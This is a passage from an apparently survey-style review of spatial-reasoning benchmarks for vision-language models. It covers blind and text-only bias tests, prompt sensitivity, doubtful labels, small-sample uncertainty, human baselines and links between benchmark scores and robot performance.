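*Same Space or Not* (October 2026) combines several of these questions. It tests whether a model given several views can find the one that contradicts the scene shown by the others. The researchers create the contradiction by changing the underlying 3D scene. They score the model's explanation as well as its choice, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks.

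*普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives results from a test by Princeton University's AI lab. Each question shows four pictures of an indoor scene, and the task is to find the odd one out, so guessing gives 25%. People chose correctly 83.3% of the time and the best model 39.7%, while most models scored below 25%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 78% for people and 20% for the best model. Nearly 30% of the models' explanations for correct choices were unsound. Moved objects and rotated views caused the most errors.

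The attempts to improve these scores help to narrow down the cause:

- **Prompts and 3D reconstruction.** Advice in the prompt and conventional reconstruction software each brought only small gains.
- **True camera parameters.** Telling the model exactly where each picture was taken from, and in which direction, brought a clear gain. Models still got more than half of the questions wrong.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on the task nearly doubled accuracy in rooms that the model had not seen.

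Models did better when given camera parameters, which shows that working out the camera positions is part of the difficulty. It is only part, because models given the true positions still failed on most questions. They also had to match objects between pictures and work out where each one should appear, which models had trouble with in the counting tests.

The gain from fine-tuning suggests that models can learn to use evidence they normally don't use. 杨 gives no starting score, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A model that doubled its accuracy from 25% would still be wrong half the time. 杨 also doesn't say whether the training changed the image encoder. If it changed only the language model, the doubling would be good evidence that the language model was already receiving the information.

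## How far can the scores be trusted?

The large gaps in these tests are usually reliable, but exact percentages and the order of closely ranked models often aren't. A model can gain marks by guessing well from a question's wording, and lose them because of a mistaken label or an awkward prompt. Many of the tests predate the strongest current models.

### Answers that don't need the picture

The usual check for guessing is a blind test, in which the model gets the question without the image. Redmond and colleagues ran a blind test on MaRiO, and many open models' scores hardly changed.

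A blind test can miss patterns that a model would pick up only through training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, 2025) looked for such patterns with Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images. They trained it on the text and correct answers of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this for each fifth, so they tested every question on a model that hadn't trained on it.

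On VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Some of the patterns were very simple. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In the depth questions of another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is the nearer object in none of 42.

Answering blind and without training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4, a difference that an ordinary blind test would not have shown.

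Brown and colleagues also released a reduced version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. Hand-written rules removed 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The table shows what happened when the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other scenes:

| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
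|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

On the original questions, the model improved almost as much without the video as with it. Someone who saw only the scores with video could mistake a better knowledge of common answers for better vision. After the selected questions were removed, the fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number at random left it at 12.4.

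The remedy is only partial, because fine-tuning still raised the blind score by 11.7 points. The rules also changed the mix of questions by removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

The same control, a text-only model trained on the same questions, would show how much of other fine-tuning gains, such as those on SpatialMosaic and ViewSpatial-Bench, could be achieved without images.

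A detailed explanation doesn't prove that a model used the image either. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes models that received no visual information and still wrote out spatial reasoning. One invented coordinates and argued that caves are typically below trees.

### Equivalent questions, different scores

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested how much the wording of a question matters. Their dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 images of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. The three open models they tested could each name at least 96% of the objects when shown one at a time. These are the percentages correct for six of the eight kinds of prompt:

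| Prompt | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 11B | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: the blender is to the left of the cupcake? | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 16 | 86 | 84 |
| Choose a statement that does not hold from four | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Is the blender to the left or to the right of the cupcake? | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 36 | 26 | 39 |
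| Fill in the relation: "The blender is to the … of the cupcake" | 52 | 74 | 84 |

Llama 3.2 scored from 26% to 98% on the same pictures. Some of this spread reflects real differences between the tasks. Filling in two blanks requires the model to name the objects in the right order, and choosing a false statement requires it to handle a negative.

Changing only the order in which the sentence names the objects gives cleaner evidence. InstructBLIP's near-chance 52% in the last row is the average of 92% when the left-hand object came first and 12% when the right-hand object did. The model probably wrote "left" most of the time, whatever the picture showed.

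All three models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones are also sensitive to prompts. In *ActionLens* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered the same 1,194 questions about video under three prompts. It scored 65.9% when it answered directly, 62.9% when told to reason step by step and 56.2% when told to plan first. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.4%, 58.2% and 56.4%. The larger model's 5.5-point lead on direct answers disappeared under the planning prompt. On questions about gaze, both models did better with the step-by-step and planning prompts than when they answered directly, so no single prompt produces a model's best score on every type of question.

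The number of answer options can also change how two models compare. On 108 of MaRiO's occlusion questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 51.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50.9% with four options. With eight options, they scored 26.9% and 39.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with six options (31.5%) than with eight. This may be chance, or it may reflect the quality of the extra options, which GPT-5.2 wrote.

Researchers can reduce these problems by asking each question in several equivalent forms and reporting the range of scores. They can also report how often a model gets every form right, since it can't do that through a habit such as always writing "left".

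### Doubtful labels and chosen weights

In the main score of VB, Tripathi's visibility benchmark, the correct answer to every base item is "false". But in one of the paper's own examples, about whether "the correct mailbox" is clearly identifiable, the label for the base photograph is "abstain". The paper doesn't reconcile the two. If the fixed label applies, a model that abstains on this item earns only 0.25.

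One label out of 300 can change the ranking when two models have close scores. GPT-4o leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.728 to 0.727 on the composite score. If abstaining on the mailbox question earned full marks, a model that abstained would gain 0.75/300 × 0.70 = 0.00175, more than that lead. Six other families also concern questions with too little context, so the same doubt could apply to them.

The composite score also depends on how its four parts are weighted, and Tripathi did not test other weights. With equal weights, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.682 and GPT-4o 0.678. GPT-5 moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.634 to 0.579, although it trails by 0.053 in the published ranking. Tripathi reports each part separately, so readers can recalculate the composite with different weights.

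Labels from scans of real rooms have different weaknesses. *ReVSI* (2026), which audits VSI-Bench, attributes some wrong labels to noisy 3D reconstructions. It also shows that a label can become wrong when a model receives only a sample of the video's frames. In one sampling setting, 535 of the 565 counting questions were still answerable, but the label was correct for only 432. In the meeting room, if the label counted all six chairs but the sampled frames showed only five, a model that counted perfectly would answer five and lose the mark.

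*Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) gives two examples from training questions built on such scans. One is about the length of a dishwasher that appears in none of the sampled frames. The other has three sofas as its answer, but a person would count them differently because the annotators followed a different convention. *ReSTI* (2026) reports that STI-Bench, another video benchmark, has under-specified questions and errors in timestamps and coordinate frames. As a remedy, ReVSI corrected the object labels, wrote new questions and matched each answer to the frames the model receives.

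Redmond and colleagues had GPT-5.2 review 375 of MaRiO's questions for clarity and consistent style, and 94.9% passed. That review did not test whether the answers were right, so the pass rate does not show that they are. However, a second human annotator had reviewed each question for spatial validity.

When something is completely hidden in a generated picture, the "correct" answer can only be what viewers would infer. Suppose six out of ten people infer that a row of chairs continues behind a generated cupboard, and a benchmark adopts the majority's answer. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would score about 60% on such questions because viewers disagree, not because of a fault in the model. Benchmark designers could collect several independent answers to each question and keep only the questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

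Rendering a 3D scene avoids this ambiguity but may reduce realism. The loss seems small in MaRiO, where five open models scored between 0.05 and 3.1 percentage points higher on real images than on simulated ones, though the questions also differed.

### What a small sample can rank

Tripathi's 21 questions about what one person knows of another's view show how little a small sample can settle. The method behind the intervals for GPT-4o and InternVL3-8B also gives intervals for the models between them:

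| | Correct answers out of 21 | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 77–99 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 65–95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 60–92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 45–83 |
| InternVL3-8B | 9 | 24–64 |

All the models answered the same questions, so a comparison of two models depends on the questions that only one of them got right. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, there can be at most four such questions. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as theirs half the time or more. GPT-4o's lead over InternVL3-8B is much too large to be due to chance. The test can therefore distinguish the best model from the worst, but it can't rank the top four.

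The true uncertainty is greater than the intervals indicate. The 21 questions come from seven families of three, and the questions in each family share photographs and wording, so a model that misunderstands one scene could lose three marks at once.

A benchmark needs about 250 independent questions for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at a score of 80%. *SpatialToM*'s three visibility tasks have 63 to 73 questions each. Adding scenes would help more than adding questions about the same scenes.

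### When people get a quarter of the answers wrong

People scored only 73.2% on MaRiO. The questions may be hard, the test-takers may have been careless, or some of the official answers may be wrong. To investigate, Redmond and colleagues examined 81 questions and found 21 that at least one person had answered incorrectly. Of the 23 wrong answers, 13 involved a reversed, mirrored or otherwise confused direction, and seven involved a wrong count, a wrong object or a misjudged distance.

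The researchers conclude that the questions are answerable but demanding. This is plausible, since people also take longer to tell left from right when they have to imagine a larger turn. But the error categories only describe how a response differs from the official answer. If the official answer reversed left and right, a person who answered correctly would appear to have confused them.

Redmond and colleagues also report that people and Gemini 2.5 Pro fail on largely different questions. On 10 questions, both the model and at least one person were wrong. That is slightly more than the 7.5 (21 × 29/81) expected if the errors were unrelated, but the sample is too small to show whether some questions are hard for both.

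The 60 questions that every human test-taker answered correctly are a fairer test of the model, because their official answers are probably right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41 of them right, or 68%, so it made many errors that doubtful labels can't explain. People score 100% on this subset only because the questions were selected that way, so the 32-point gap exaggerates the difference between people and the model. The overall human score is based on 81 questions and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

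People can score low on a test overall and still find some of its tasks easy. *SITE* (Wang, Tan and colleagues) combines 8,068 multiple-choice spatial questions, most of them from existing datasets. Its scores correct for guessing, so 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Seven people averaged 67.5 on a sample of the questions, with 52.5 on movement and navigation and 87.5 on questions that require several views.

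In another SITE task, the test-taker sees an image from a camera worn by a person and must find the matching view from a camera elsewhere in the scene, or the reverse. People scored 100 in both directions, while GPT-4o scored 29 and 38 on the same questions. For a study of viewpoint, this human score is far more informative than the overall human score of 67.5.

### Old models and a recent tie with people

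Many of the most striking failures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. CAPTURE and O-Bench, for example, appeared before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Blueprint-Bench allows a comparison of older and newer models on the same task.

Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint-Bench*, introduced the task of turning about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior into a floor plan, for each of 50 apartments. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which dates from May 2026, gives these scores, where 0 is the random baseline and 1 is perfect:

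| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Tripathi had tested by March 2026. The best score has risen by about 0.04 a month, so a year-old result is a poor guide to how well current models do. Newer versions don't always do better, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Claude Opus 4.7.

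The tie between the models and people is less certain than it appears. The models worked on all 50 apartments, while people worked on only 12, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The models could also keep notes from one apartment to the next and so learn how apartments are usually laid out.

Half of the score measures whether the model's plan connects the right rooms. It divides the number of connections that appear in both the model's plan and the real one by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose the real hall leads to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and the kitchen leads to the living room. If the model's plan connects the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and living room, two connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, which gives 2/5 = 0.4.

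To get the connections right, a model has to recognise the same doorway or room in different photographs, a skill called cross-view correspondence that models also struggled with in the counting tests. But the test has no questions about what an observer can see or what is behind a sofa. The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a model could draw every apartment as its mirror image without losing marks, even though a robot using that plan would turn the wrong way at every corner. Matching human scores on this test therefore doesn't show that a model has mastered occlusion or another person's left and right.

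### Do the scores predict what a robot can do?

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.902 between SITE scores and performance with a simulated robot arm. They fine-tuned four VLMs on demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks, and measured how far the arm ended up from the target object:

| | SITE score | Average final distance | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 18.4 | 0.268 | 0 |
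| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.5 | 0.139 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.2 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 0.030 | 38 |

Wang and colleagues call this a "toy experiment", and four models are too few to establish a correlation. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to almost 1. The two 7B models differ by only 1.2 points on SITE, but one completed 38% of the attempts and the other completed none. Much of that difference must come from something other than the ability SITE measures.

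Models may score well on LIBERO partly by memorizing demonstrations. Researchers usually fine-tune models on the benchmark's demonstrations and then test them from a fixed set of starting positions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) therefore examines how much of this success a program could match just by retrieving demonstrations. It cites studies in which performance fell substantially when the camera's viewpoint or the layout of the objects changed. Success on LIBERO is thus weak evidence that a model can handle new viewpoints.

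A controlled comparison would vary only the VLM. *VLM4VLA* (2026) describes a design that connects different VLMs to the same simple control system and trains and tests them the same way in several simulators. The models receive no data from the robot's joints or touch sensors, so they have to rely on images and text.

MaRiO compares visibility and action more indirectly. Across 19 open models, occlusion scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with distance scores, but only 0.61 with navigation scores. Even the weaker correlation provides little evidence about robots, because navigation in MaRiO means choosing a written route from four options, and many of the open models could beat chance on it without any images.
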